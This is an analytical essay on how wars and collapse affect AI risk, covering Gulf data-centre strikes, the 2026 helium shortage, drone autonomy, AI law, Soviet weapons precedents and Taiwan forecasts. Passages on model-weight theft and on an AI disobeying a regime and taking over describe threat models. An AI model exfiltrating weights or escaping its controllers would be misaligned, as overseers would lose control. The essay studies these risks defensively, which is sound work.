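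On 15 September, Amazon told customers that it could not restore access to anything stored only in one of its UAE zones or only in its Bahrain region (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). BOL News' *AWS says It can't restore cloud services in Bahrain, UAE* adds that Amazon was still trying to recover the other two UAE zones and would have no more news for Bahrain until early 2027.

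The damage evidently got worse between March and September, so the length of the disruption does not show how long it takes to repair three damaged buildings. In March, one UAE zone was working normally and Amazon reported damage at a single site in Bahrain. By September, all three UAE zones had problems and several Bahrain sites had damage beyond what the system was designed to withstand. A ceasefire that began on 8 April broke down on 8 July. On 21 July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who had claimed the March strikes, said that their cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain. Nobody could independently verify this, according to *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (Altawell, 2026). Press reports still attribute the whole loss to the March drones, and Amazon has not explained the difference between March and September.

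Most customers of the Gulf data centres recovered much sooner than the buildings did, because they restored backups or copied their data to other regions. This worked because they had undamaged data centres to move to, working cables to send the data through, and a supplier rich enough to waive some of their bills. A customer in a worldwide collapse would have none of these, and would be more like the minority of Gulf customers whose only copy was in a damaged building.

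### Data centres as military targets

Iran said afterwards that it had hit the Bahrain site on purpose. Its Fars News Agency said the aim was to find out how such centres supported the enemy's military and intelligence work. Kahn writes that the US military runs some of its computing on Amazon's cloud. Several news organisations also reported that the military used Anthropic's model Claude, which runs on that cloud, to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran. It is not known whether the drones interrupted any of this.

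Iran then threatened other technology companies. On 11 March, a news agency linked to the Revolutionary Guards published a list of offices and infrastructure in the Gulf and Israel belonging to American firms, including Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle, according to The New Republic's *Iran to Target Tech Companies Like Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. On 31 March, the Guards named 18 companies and threatened to destroy one of their facilities for every further assassination of an Iranian leader, starting the next evening. The full list, in Ta Nea's *Φρουροί της Επανάστασης* (2026), also includes Apple, Meta, Intel, Boeing, JP Morgan and two companies from the UAE, one of them the AI developer G42. The Guards accused the companies of helping to design and track assassination targets, according to TAG24's *Iran unveils list of US tech giants to be targeted*, and advised their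 employees to leave their workplaces.

Iran was still making threats on 30 November, when Mohsen Rezaei, the head of its Supreme National Security Council, said that if America attacked again, Iran could cause the worst economic crisis of the century by striking US-linked data centres in the region. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) quotes his warning that no American family's investments would escape. Judging by March, when the disruption stayed local, he was exaggerating. But a large AI data centre costs at least $50 billion per gigawatt, so a successful strike on one would be far more expensive than any Iranian strike so far.

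An army's use of commercial AI can make a bank's data centre a target, which is the important change for AI risk. Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London whom Kahn interviewed, expects this to help local wars spread, because a country that relies on drones and remote computing may have its command centres and servers in other countries. AI would then give a state at war a reason to attack its neighbours, whereas the earlier arguments about conflict were mostly that war makes people careless with AI. Kallenborn also found, after many conversations with senior officials, that "basically no one is thinking about these risks in a systematic way."

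### How a gas shortage reached the chip factories

The war threatened AI more by disrupting the helium supply than through drone attacks. Helium is a by-product of natural gas, and Qatar, one of the largest gas exporters, produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres of helium in 2025. Production at its Ras Laffan plant had stopped by 2 March, after Iranian strikes. Two days earlier, the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow route out of the Persian Gulf, had closed to most ships. According to an estimate in Zawya's *Helium prices soar as Qatar LNG halt exposes fragile supply chain*, the two events together removed about 5.2 million cubic metres of helium a month from the market.

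Chip factories use helium to cool silicon wafers and the machines that print the finest circuits on them, to carry reactive chemicals, and to find leaks in vacuum chambers. Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat* says that helium has no workable substitute in any of these uses. Helium is also hard to stockpile because most of it travels as a liquid that slowly boils away, so suppliers have roughly 45 days to deliver it.

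The countries that make the most advanced chips had relied heavily on Qatar. South Korea bought 64.7% of its helium there in 2025. Hsiao (2026) found in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* that Taiwan got nearly 88% of its rare-gas imports from Qatar, up from 46% four years earlier. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine caused a shortage of helium and neon in 2022, South Korea looked for more suppliers, but Taiwan came to rely more on a single country. MacAskill's doubts about whether societies remember their disasters seem to apply even to a four-year-old shortage in an industry worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

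In March there was good reason to be alarmed about the helium outage. Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, warned that if it lasted more than about two weeks, gas distributors might have to move equipment and approve new suppliers, which could take months. Headlines turned this into a "two-week clock" for the chip industry, and other reports said the shortage would reach factories within weeks. But in Tom's Hardware's *Qatar helium shutdown puts chip supply chain on a two-week clock*, the South Korean memory maker SK hynix says it has enough stock and other sources, and Taiwan's TSMC says it expects no notable effect.

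### What had happened by late 2026

The helium shortage was as bad as predicted. The price of helium for immediate delivery rose by 40% to 100% in March and had tripled by October, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. Most buyers have long-term contracts, so the average customer probably paid less. Ukrainian attacks on Russian energy sites and Russian export controls reduced supply further, according to *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate* (Krugel, 2026).

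It's less clear how long the shortage will last. Qatar has said that Ras Laffan needs at least three years to return to full operation, and some estimates go up to five. But in October, Kornbluth said in Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026) that the shortage would probably end at once if the strait reopened. Both claims could be true. In March, Qatar's state energy company expected the damage to reduce its helium exports by 14% a year, which is under 5% of world supply. If that estimate was right, the shortage exists mostly because ships can't collect the helium, rather than because of the damage.

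Chip production, meanwhile, kept growing. The table compares the figures.

| Measure | Earlier | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales per month | $88.8 billion (February) | $172.6 billion on average |
| Silicon wafers shipped, in square inches | 3,313 million (third quarter of 2025) | 3,756 million |
| Chip-making equipment, change on a year before | | up 45%, to $48.8 billion |

The February figure comes from Evertiq's *Global semiconductor sales increase substantially in February* (2026), and the later one from Chen's *Global chip sales top US$500 billion in a single quarter* (2026). Sales in dollars exaggerate the growth because they also rise when chip prices rise. Between the second and third quarters, sales rose by 24.1%, but the area of silicon shipped rose by only 5.1%. Revenue per square inch therefore rose by about 18%, so most of the increase in sales probably came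 from higher prices or a shift to more expensive chips.

Wafer shipments are a better measure of physical output. SEMI's *Worldwide Silicon Wafer Shipments Increase 13.4% Year-on-Year in Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the 13.4% rise to demand from AI and a recovery in industry. Factories can store wafers unused, so shipments aren't a count of finished chips. But a factory that expected to run out of helium would be unlikely to order more silicon, and even less likely to order new machines. SEMI's (2026) equipment figures were the third record in a row.

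The sharp fall in chip production that some people feared in March did not happen. But nobody knows how many chips the industry would have made without the shortage, so it may still have done harm.

### Why the chips kept coming

The chip industry's small share of world helium use explains a good deal of this. Krugel's article estimates that share at 10–15%, and CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues* estimates it at about a fifth. After losing Qatar's third of the supply, the world still had more than three times as much helium as chipmakers needed. Suppliers usually rank their customers in an emergency, and Kornbluth expected hospital scanners and rockets to get all the helium they needed, chipmakers about 95%, and welders, divers and balloon sellers a good deal less. One university laboratory was offered half of what it had received the year before.

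American producers filled much of the remaining gap. By July the United States had become the main source of helium and similar gases for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). By October its helium exports had risen 70% since the war began. Some suppliers were also drawing on reserves in underground salt caverns.

This is resource scarcity in the strict sense, because someone could still decide who went short, and they favoured AI. That is a concern for anyone who hopes a shortage will automatically slow AI down. As long as the chip industry can outbid a university, or a government considers chips essential, others will run short first.

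The same arithmetic suggests that the protection would not extend to a second loss on the scale of the first, which would hurt much more. The most likely place for one is Wyoming, where a single plant produces most American helium. If that plant also stopped, chipmakers would be competing for the remainder with hospitals and weapons factories, which have strong claims of their own. In a global collapse, the main difficulty might be delivering helium rather than having enough of it. A factory in Taiwan could stand idle while helium sat in a Wyoming cavern, because nobody was insuring ships or honouring contracts, and the gas would boil away within weeks of leaving the cavern.

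Energy followed a similar pattern. Besides affecting diesel, the war raised American petrol prices by more than 50% between January and October and cut off Qatari gas. This made data centres more expensive to run and to back up, but record orders for chip equipment suggest that investors kept investing. AI companies did complain of a shortage of computing power in 2026, and the head of one Amazon partner company told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce it is. He was describing a boom in which demand had outrun supply, rather than a collapse.

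### Whether the Gulf gave up on AI

The Gulf states had planned to become one of the world's main places to run AI. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar intended to build a combined 8–10 gigawatts of capacity, about half of it on one campus in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI as the first tenant. After the strikes, many commentators assumed these plans would be abandoned.

In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*, written for the Middle East Institute, Soliman (2026) argues that the Gulf still has major advantages in AI despite the war. It has state funds that can wait decades for a return, some of the cheapest energy in the world, and customers nearby in East Africa and South Asia. Users in South Asia get a reply from a Gulf data centre in 25–40 milliseconds, compared with 150–200 from the American east coast. Soliman adds that threatened states often invest more in the industry under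 threat, citing Taiwan's chip factories.

Soliman also points out that Gulf air defences worked well. Up to 6 May, they had stopped about 95% of the 5,208 drones and 93% of the 2,201 ballistic missiles that Iran launched, while 253 drones and 150 missiles got through. Those rates are impressive for a city but less reassuring for a data centre that has to run all the time. If each drone has a 5% chance of getting through and Iran sends 20 at one site, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. That drone may be able to shut the site down without hitting the servers, since the cooling units and generators usually stand outside.

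Soliman wrote in May, during the ceasefire, and drew partly on conversations with Gulf officials, who had an interest in sounding confident. In September OpenAI had still not signed its lease in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE was considering spreading the campus across the country and putting parts of it underground. But Microsoft was building a 200-megawatt site in Abu Dhabi, and both Amazon and Microsoft said they would open data centres in Saudi Arabia by the end of the year. On this evidence, Soliman is right that the strikes didn't end the plans, though they have slowed them and made them more expensive.

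Which projects are delayed may not matter much for the risk from AI, because a gigawatt of computing capacity can train the same models in Louisiana as in Abu Dhabi. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and a few weeks before it gave up on Bahrain it announced another $6 billion campus in Louisiana. The war would slow AI as a whole only if Gulf governments ran short of the money they invest in it, and Soliman concedes that the war has already tightened their budgets.

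### Ukraine and weapons that finish the attack alone

Ukraine and Russia have fought a much longer war, in which both soldiers and reliable radio links have been scarce. Small attack drones usually need a pilot, who watches video from the drone and steers it by radio. Jamming typically blocks the signal on the final approach, when the drone is far from its pilot and close to the enemy's jammer. Both armies have therefore used drones with software that locks on to a target in the video and keeps steering towards it after the signal is lost.

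With these drones, a person still picks the target and approves the attack, but the pilot can't call it off after losing contact. A drone that flies at 25 metres per second and loses contact 500 metres from its target will fly for another 20 seconds, and nobody can stop it if an ambulance pulls up in that time.

A shortage of soldiers also encourages armies to use drones that can guide themselves. A pilot who doesn't have to guide every drone to the end can move on to the next one sooner, so the same crew can make more attacks. Armies are then tempted to let the drone search an area and choose its own target, which would need no signal and little work from a pilot, but would mean that no person had approved that particular attack. It is hard to establish how far either army has gone in doing this, because the difference between a drone that follows a pilot's choice of target and one that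 makes its own can be a software setting, and video of an explosion doesn't show who chose the target.

Both armies also have a way around jamming that keeps the pilot in control. They fly drones that unroll a fibre-optic cable behind them, which carries the video and the pilot's commands without radio. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but the pilot stays in charge until the end. Jamming has therefore led to one solution that reduces human control and another that preserves it. This shows that whether a crisis makes people rely more on AI depends on which alternatives engineers can find and how cheap they are.

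The software in such a drone recognises shapes and steers. It can't plan or deceive anyone, so it doesn't show how advanced AI would behave in a war. The relevant evidence is that people accepted less control when the alternative was a drone that missed. Ukraine has also had foreign money and parts throughout the war. Soliman notes that its defence-technology industry grew under bombardment and that Western firms expanded there because of the war, which a country cut off from the world economy could not expect.

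### Rules that changed, and rules that didn't

The clearest wartime change in regulation was in the UAE, which normally requires domestic companies to keep certain data inside the country. After the strikes, it let some of them move their data abroad. This was a sensible way to keep banks running, but it left the UAE with less control over the data. The change didn't add or remove any limits on AI, so it isn't an example of a crisis leading a government to relax its AI rules.

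Governments otherwise concentrated on materials. South Korea began investigating the supply of 14 materials and types of equipment that its chip factories get largely from the Middle East. China temporarily banned helium exports, and the US Department of Energy put helium back on its list of critical materials. These actions fit the claim that an emergency draws officials towards supplies and away from slower dangers, but they are weak evidence for it because no one has counted the AI inspections or safety rules that the same officials would have worked on instead.

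It is hard to find a documented case of a government or AI company loosening or tightening its rules on the use of AI because of the Iran war or the helium shortage. Perhaps oversight held up well, or perhaps there was little to loosen, especially in military work, where Claude was reportedly already being used to identify targets in the war's first days. The changes may also have happened quietly. The UAE's exemption became known only because people in the industry told a newspaper about it, and it would be even harder to find out that an official had stopped checking an AI system during an emergency.

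## What history suggests about control of AI after a collapse

Officials in the UAE could relax their data rules during the war because they still had a working ministry and companies that answered to it. AI laws depend on both. A collapse could remove both while leaving some data centres and trained models intact. The closest precedent is the end of the Soviet Union in 1991, which left behind nuclear weapons, nerve gas and germ laboratories.

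### What AI laws take for granted

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If lives are in immediate danger, they have 24 hours to warn an authority such as the police. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish on their websites a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the office a summary of any risks they find in their own use of their models.

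In New York, developers have a shorter deadline of 72 hours to report an incident under the State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

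A report only helps if someone at the company notices the incident, can reach the regulator, and finds an official there with time to act. California's reports go to the agency that coordinates the state's response to earthquakes and wildfires, and its staff would probably have little time for them in a collapse.

Enforcement also needs courts. In California, only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which can't exceed $1 million per violation. New York allows up to $3 million for repeat violations. Employees whose company retaliates against them for reporting a danger can ask a California judge to stop the retaliation. None of this would deter anybody if the courts had shut or the dollar had lost its value.

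Some of the legal definitions would also stop covering the companies they were written for. Most of the duties, and all of the penalties, apply only to developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A company whose income collapsed would escape them the following year, though its models would be as capable as before. New York also charges the running costs of its new office to these large developers, so the office would lose its budget if they went bankrupt.

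Neither law contains much about people who take over a model that someone else trained. A militia that only ran a stolen copy would not count as a developer in either state. New York does require a new filing when a model changes owner, which would help with a bankruptcy sale but not with a seizure. New York's law also defines a "person" as a nongovernmental body, so the law would not cover an army. California's law excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. It also overrides any rules on the subject that cities and counties had made since the start of 2025. If the state government failed, those cities and counties might be the only authorities left, and they would have no such rules of their own.

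In both states, the theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury. If someone stole a model in the first week of a blackout, the developer would not have to report it unless someone was hurt or killed as a result.

Losing these laws might not matter much in itself. They mostly require companies to disclose what they are doing, and neither state has to approve a model before its release. Losing the companies' security staff would probably be more serious, because the laws leave protecting the weights to the companies.

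### Who would hold the machines and the models

A data centre is useless without power, so whoever controls the electricity would probably decide what happens to it. A city council that controlled the nearest dam might well switch the data centre off and keep the water pumps running, which would be the safest outcome. An army has its own fuel, guards and engineers, and would want AI for intelligence work and targeting. A company could stay in charge as long as it could pay its guards. An armed group might seize the site quickly, but without technicians it would probably sell the chips.

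Someone who seized a data centre would not necessarily get the model. Developers often rent space in data centres owned by other companies, and they can encrypt the weights so that they are unusable without the key. A handful of employees living hundreds of kilometres away might hold that key. In that case, their loyalties would matter more than who legally owned the site.

This is guesswork about AI, but states have lost control of dangerous technology before.

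### Nuclear weapons without a state

When the Soviet Union broke up, it left roughly 10,000 long-range nuclear weapons in four new countries. About 7,000 were in Russia, 1,500 in Ukraine, 1,300 in Kazakhstan and 80 in Belarus. Outsiders did not know exactly how many smaller battlefield weapons there were, or where they were. Ukraine had the world's third-largest nuclear arsenal on its soil, although Moscow kept the launch codes. By the end of 1996, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus had sent their warheads to Russia.

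This went better than many people had feared, partly because the Soviet state did not vanish completely. Russia took over its nuclear command, and the guards mostly stayed at their posts. The other reason was foreign help. In 1991, US senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress to pay for securing and destroying Soviet weapons. The US also worked with Russia to protect stored warheads and shut down the reactors that made plutonium for bombs, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

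The programme kept unusually good records. The table lists some of its results up to May 2013, taken from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013).

| Work | Done by May 2013 | Target for 2018 | Share done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear warheads deactivated | 7,616 | 9,265 | 82% |
| Intercontinental missiles destroyed | 926 | 1,288 | 72% |
| Missile submarines destroyed | 33 | 40 | 83% |
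| Weapons storage sites with better security | 24 | 24 | 100% |
| Chemical weapons agent destroyed, in tonnes | 4,127.8 | 5,476.6 | 75% |

Most of the warheads were deactivated early. The total had reached 6,760 by the end of 2005, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Year End Nuclear Progress Report* (2005), or about 480 a year for the first 14 years. The rate then fell to about 115 a year. Carnegie describes these warheads as destroyed, but the official term is "deactivated", which can mean that a warhead was removed from its missile and stored.

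These figures measure the work completed, but not how much it reduced the danger. Arms treaties would have required some of the cuts anyway, and nobody knows how many weapons would have gone missing without the American money. Still, it is encouraging that there is no confirmed case of anyone stealing a complete Soviet warhead.

The record on nuclear material is worse. In 1992, an engineer, Leonid Smirnov, stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a research plant in Podolsk, near Moscow. He took small amounts over several months, and the plant didn't notice because each theft was within the losses its accounts allowed for. In 2005, Carnegie was still recommending a faster programme to fully protect Russia's weapon-usable material by 2008. The danger after the Soviet collapse therefore lasted well over a decade, even though Russia had a functioning state and a rich country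 paid for much of the work.

### Unpaid scientists and hidden germs

Guards and locks could not stop weapons scientists from taking their knowledge abroad. Many went months without pay in the 1990s, and foreign governments had reason to recruit them. In 1992, Russian officials stopped dozens of missile specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to North Korea. In 1994, a Moscow centre funded by the United States, Europe and Japan began paying former weapons scientists to do civilian research. Most seem to have stayed in Russia, though it's hard to know whether this was because of the grants, patriotism or a reluctance to move abroad.

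AI researchers would be in a similar position if their employers failed. They know how to train models and how to remove a model's safeguards, and some of them would have had access to the weights. Paying a few thousand people to do harmless work would be cheap for any government that still had money. The airport case shows that ordinary border police can help, but they couldn't stop a researcher from advising a foreign buyer over the internet.

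The Soviet Union had also employed tens of thousands of researchers in a secret biological weapons programme, as Nick Beckstead mentions in GiveWell's *The long-term significance of reducing global catastrophic risks* (2015). Foreign inspectors could not count germs as they counted missiles, because a laboratory can grow a few cells into as many as it wants and a missing vial is easy to overlook. The American programme therefore tracked its work in biology by counting facilities. The American Security Project lists 39 stations for monitoring biological threats among its achievements, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency reported that it had secured just under 60% of the laboratories it planned to. Neither figure shows how much dangerous material remained or who had it.

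A government may not know about all the weapons it owns. In 2004, the Nunn-Lugar programme expanded to Albania, which had asked for help destroying newly found chemical weapons. Albania finished destroying them in 2007, according to *History of the Nunn-Lugar Program*. When Albania's government broke down in 1997, crowds looted army depots across the country, and it was largely luck that nobody took the chemical weapons too.

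All of these cases had outside help. After a global collapse, the United States might not exist to pay the scientists or build the fences. The Soviet case is therefore good evidence about what happens when one state collapses while others still function, but it probably makes a worldwide collapse look more manageable than it would be.

### Why model weights are harder to guard than warheads

An inventory can reveal the theft of a warhead but not of an AI model, because a thief can copy the model and leave the original in place. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on a drive the size of a wallet and take a little over two hours to send over a gigabit connection. Logs might record the transfer, but the people best placed to steal a model can often edit the logs.

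Germs are a closer comparison to AI models than warheads are, because a small sample of germs can multiply, just as one copy of a model can be turned into many. If the comparison holds, a recovering government could not work out how many copies of a model existed, so it would have to look for the places where people could use them.

Weights have one large advantage over everything the Soviet Union left behind, because their owner can delete them within minutes. More than 20 years after the Soviet collapse, a quarter of the chemical agent that the programme meant to destroy was still there. A developer that saw a collapse coming could erase most of its copies in advance. Suppose it keeps copies at ten sites, and each site has a 3% chance of losing one to a thief. If the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one is about 26%. With three sites, it falls to about 9%.

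But if a company deleted every copy of a model it had aligned, it would leave survivors to repeat the dangerous work of building one. It would also have to act while its engineers still had power and access, probably before anyone was sure that a collapse had begun. A company fighting bankruptcy would be reluctant to destroy its most valuable property.

Encrypting the weights is a less drastic option. Anyone who seized them without the key would be in a similar position to Ukraine when it had the missiles but not the launch codes. A developer could divide the key among several people in different countries, so that no single army could force them all to cooperate. If too many of these people died, nobody could read the weights again. Unless the chips have special protection built in, encryption doesn't help while a model is running, because the chips need the weights in readable form.

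A thief would also need compute to run stolen weights. The trillion-weight model would need about 1,000 gigabytes of fast memory, which a single server with eight large AI chips can provide, and one generator could power that server. Guarding the big data centres would therefore prevent a thief from running thousands of copies, but the thief could still run one. A warhead has no equivalent limit, since a single one can destroy a city.

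Open-weight models make much of the protection against model theft pointless, because anyone can already download them. In normal times, a secret model is only some months ahead of the best open one, so a theft matters less as open models catch up. A collapse that halted training everywhere would stop them from catching up. The last secret models trained before the collapse might then remain the most capable in the world for decades, and whoever had copies would keep the advantage.

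### Whether democracy would come back

In the decades or centuries after a global collapse, control of AI would depend on which kinds of governments formed. Beckstead and MacAskill both expect those governments to be worse on average than today's, but a more recent essay argues that nobody can be that confident.

Beckstead's GiveWell essay starts with how poorly we understand the progress of the last few centuries. Historians don't agree on why democracy spread, slavery ended in law and violence declined. Beckstead compares humanity to someone looking after a sapling with almost no experience of saplings. That person couldn't be confident that the sapling would still become a great redwood after losing 40% of its branches. The world wars and the 1918 influenza each killed about 5% of the world's people or fewer, so the recovery from them is weak evidence about what would follow a catastrophe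 that killed a third.

Beckstead then describes how a catastrophe could make things worse. It might hit open societies hardest, leaving authoritarian ones relatively stronger. It might also reverse the decline in war between states, so that governments put more effort into weapons. Beckstead thinks a superintelligence would be much more likely to be misaligned if less capable scientists built it for an authoritarian regime in a violent world.

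In *Better Futures*, MacAskill lists preventing disasters short of extinction among the ways to improve the long-term future. *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?*, a reply by OscarD (2026), quotes his more specific predictions. MacAskill expects culture to be less cooperative, trusting, impartial and open-minded after a catastrophe. He also thinks the world today is more democratic than one should expect if history ran again.

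The Black Death, the worst catastrophe on Beckstead's list, does not clearly support this pessimism. It killed between 30% and 60% of Europeans in the fourteenth century. A reader, Colin Rust, pointed out that life then improved for many peasants in western Europe, where labour became scarce, wages rose and serfdom declined. Beckstead replied that rapid progress had not yet begun, so the plague couldn't have interrupted it. That is fair, but it also means the plague can't be used to show that a catastrophe makes societies less free. Political change also went the other way in eastern Europe, where landlords later tightened serfdom.

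OscarD's reply challenges the claim that democracies would suffer most. A nuclear war would leave Russia and China in ruins as well as America and Europe, and the soot would mostly darken the northern hemisphere. The places with the best prospects would be Australia, New Zealand, southern South America and perhaps South Africa, which are unusually democratic. OscarD made this list partly by asking language models, though a separate study also ranks Australia, New Zealand and Iceland among the places most resilient to a sudden loss of sunlight. The argument is persuasive for a nuclear winter but weaker for a pandemic, which could spare any country that closed its borders quickly.

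### A count of 74 civilisations

OscarD also tried to estimate how often democracy arises without an earlier example to copy. The AI model Claude listed 74 major civilisations and scored each on how democratic it was and how much it owed to earlier democracies. About four seemed to have developed democracy independently: ancient Greece, ancient India, the Iroquois, and Tlaxcala, a state in what is now Mexico. OscarD concludes that if more than a few dozen separate societies survived a collapse, at least one would probably develop some democratic features.

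OscarD calls this weak evidence and checked only the borderline cases by hand. It is hard to decide what counts as a democracy or an independent origin. Many of the 74 also came after Greece and could have borrowed from it, so the rate among societies with no model to copy may be higher than four in 74. Democracy might also have appeared with industry even without ancient Greece.

Even if the count is right, a high chance that some society becomes democratic does not make it likely that a democracy will be the one to rebuild advanced AI. At a rate of four in 74, or 5.4%, the chance that at least one of 36 isolated societies becomes democratic is about 86%, but on average only about two of the 36 would. If every society were equally likely to industrialise first, the chance that a democracy would be the one to rebuild advanced AI would be only about 5%.

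OscarD answers that each democracy would be more likely than each autocracy to industrialise first, because open political institutions help economies grow. If it were ten times as likely, and there were two democracies and 34 autocracies, the chance of a democracy being first would be 20 in 54, or 37%. So the optimism depends mostly on the claim about growth, which rests on the history of a world where democracies and autocracies traded with each other. The Soviet Union and China both industrialised without democracy.

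Memory of democracy may be a better reason for hope. If rebuilding took a century or two, people in Australia or New Zealand would still know that they had once had elections, and many would want them back. The 74 civilisations mostly started without such a precedent. For this reason, OscarD expects a recovered civilisation to be democratic, though probably somewhat less so than the world is now.

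OscarD expects values more generally to change little in either direction. Ruthless people might do best in the first months by looting, but within a few years communities that cooperated would probably outlast them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* also says that a fairly humane culture might emerge again as civilisation matured. Brian Tomasik, who wrote it, still worries about a race to build advanced AI. He guesses that such a race could make the future 10% to 1,000% worse than a slow and cautious approach would, a range that mostly reflects how little anyone knows.

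A more hopeful argument is that if a collapse set technology back by centuries, institutions might mature before AI returned. Beckstead doubts that a catastrophe would slow technology more than it slowed social progress, and in 2015 he expected civilisation to be reasonably well prepared for advanced AI if nothing disturbed it. That expectation looks more doubtful in 2026, with companies racing each other and the first state laws only just arriving.

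OscarD is right that the existing arguments don't justify much confidence. A moderately worse political outcome still seems more likely than a better one, because free and peaceful societies have been uncommon in history and the survivors would start out poor and frightened.

### Bad government at the wrong moment

A recovery of democracy would come too late if advanced AI arrived first. In a comment on OscarD's essay, Denkenberger gives two reasons. A damaged world might be more likely to fall under a single totalitarian government, which could then become permanent. Even if worse values were temporary, people might build them into advanced AI, which could keep those values in place after people would otherwise have changed their minds.

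Dictatorships have usually ended because the dictator died, the army changed sides, the economy failed or too many people stopped obeying. Advanced AI could stop each of these from ending a dictatorship. A government with AI soldiers and police wouldn't have to worry about mutiny. If AI ran the economy, workers couldn't bring the government down by going on strike. A dictator could also train AI officials to keep following his principles after his death, and they could be copied exactly whenever a machine wore out. His principles would last only if the AI were well aligned with the regime, so success at alignment would make this particular danger worse.

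The timing of AI then matters more than whether democracy eventually returns. Suppose a collapse leaves the leading society under a dictatorship that has a 10% chance each decade of giving way to a lasting democracy. If the society builds advanced AI after 200 years, the chance that it is still a dictatorship is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The chance is 59% if it takes 50 years and 90% if it takes ten.

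On these invented numbers, a shallow collapse is more dangerous in this respect than a deep one. It could bring an emergency government to power while leaving enough chips and engineers to finish advanced AI within a few years. A deep collapse would do far more harm to the people who lived through it, but would give their descendants longer to replace a bad government before they came close to advanced AI again. Real dictatorships may be harder to remove than these numbers assume, and real democracies can fail, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

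A dictatorship that develops advanced AI first would not necessarily lock in its rule. Its AI might disobey it, which could lead to an AI takeover. Rival states could also build their own AI and prevent any one government from ruling everyone. And a democracy might lock in its own mistakes just as firmly, since voters have supported many things that later generations found appalling.

The most useful precautions are ones governments could take before any collapse. *How to make the future better* recommends stopping democracies from turning into autocracies and making it harder for existing autocracies to use AI to entrench themselves. The new American state laws do little about either, because they regulate companies. An emergency government that took over a frontier developer's data centres could train a model to be loyal to that government without breaking California's law or New York's.

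## Forecasts of how a war over Taiwan would change AI risk

An attack on Taiwan could start a war between great powers and cut off most of the world's advanced chips, so forecasters often use it to study how a crisis might affect AI. China claims the self-governing island as its territory. According to *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?*, the Swedish Institute of International Affairs' review of forecasts, analysts consider Taiwan the most likely trigger for a war between China and the United States.

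The chip shortage could begin before any fighting. ASPI Strategist's *The Taiwan scenarios 4* describes a hypothetical Chinese siege that stops Taiwan's chip exports within a week without a shot being fired. In this scenario, a clash with the United States becomes more likely the longer the siege lasts.

### How much still depends on Taiwan

McGuire and Ottinger's *Formosa* puts Taiwan's share of advanced chip-making at about 70% in 2025. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Course à l'IA* still described Taiwan's share as the overwhelming majority in August 2026.

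The main alternative is in Arizona, where Taiwan's TSMC is building a group of factories. *TSMC weighs margin hit against long-term AI payoff in US push* (Chen, 2026) reports that the company added $100 billion in July to an earlier commitment of $165 billion. The table shows the first four factories' progress by mid-2026, based on La Nouvelle Tribune and *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). A smaller number of nanometres means a newer generation of chips.

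| Arizona factory | Generation | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nanometres | In production and profitable |
| Second | 3 nanometres | Built; equipment due in late 2026, volume production in the second half of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nanometres and newer | Under construction; equipment due in September 2027 |
| Fourth | | Site preparation |

When the whole site is finished, about 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and newer chips will be in the United States and the rest in Taiwan. Samsung also plans to open a factory in Texas in 2027. But Taiwan's economy minister says TSMC is also building or planning 16 plants on the island, including plants that package finished chips, and that the United States could never match that number, according to TechNews' *經長：台積電在台灣將建 16 座廠，美國怎麼蓋都達不到* (2026).

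If war began in early 2027, Arizona's factories would therefore be making only 4-nanometre chips. A war ten years later would probably do much less damage to the chip supply. Chipmakers got through the helium shortage of 2026 by outbidding other buyers, but they would not be able to buy replacements for factories destroyed in a war.

### An estimate of 1.5 percentage points

In *Formosa*, Joel McGuire estimates that an invasion of Taiwan would add about 1.5 percentage points to the chance that a catastrophe kills at least 10% of the world's people by 2100. Nuclear war accounts for 0.9 points, and AI and biological disasters together account for 0.6. McGuire forecasts wars as a hobby, spent about 40 hours on the estimate and claims no expertise, but he came fourth out of 3,909 people in a contest to forecast the war in Ukraine.

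The nuclear part multiplies three probabilities:

37% (China invades within ten years) × 50% (the United States intervenes) × 5% (the war turns nuclear) = 0.9%

The 37% comes from about 800 forecasters, while McGuire's own estimate is 25%. Forecasters put the chance of American intervention at 62%, but McGuire lowered it to 50% because the Trump administration seemed less willing to defend other countries. Using McGuire's own figures throughout would give 0.6%, and using the forecasters' figures for the first two steps would give 1.1%.

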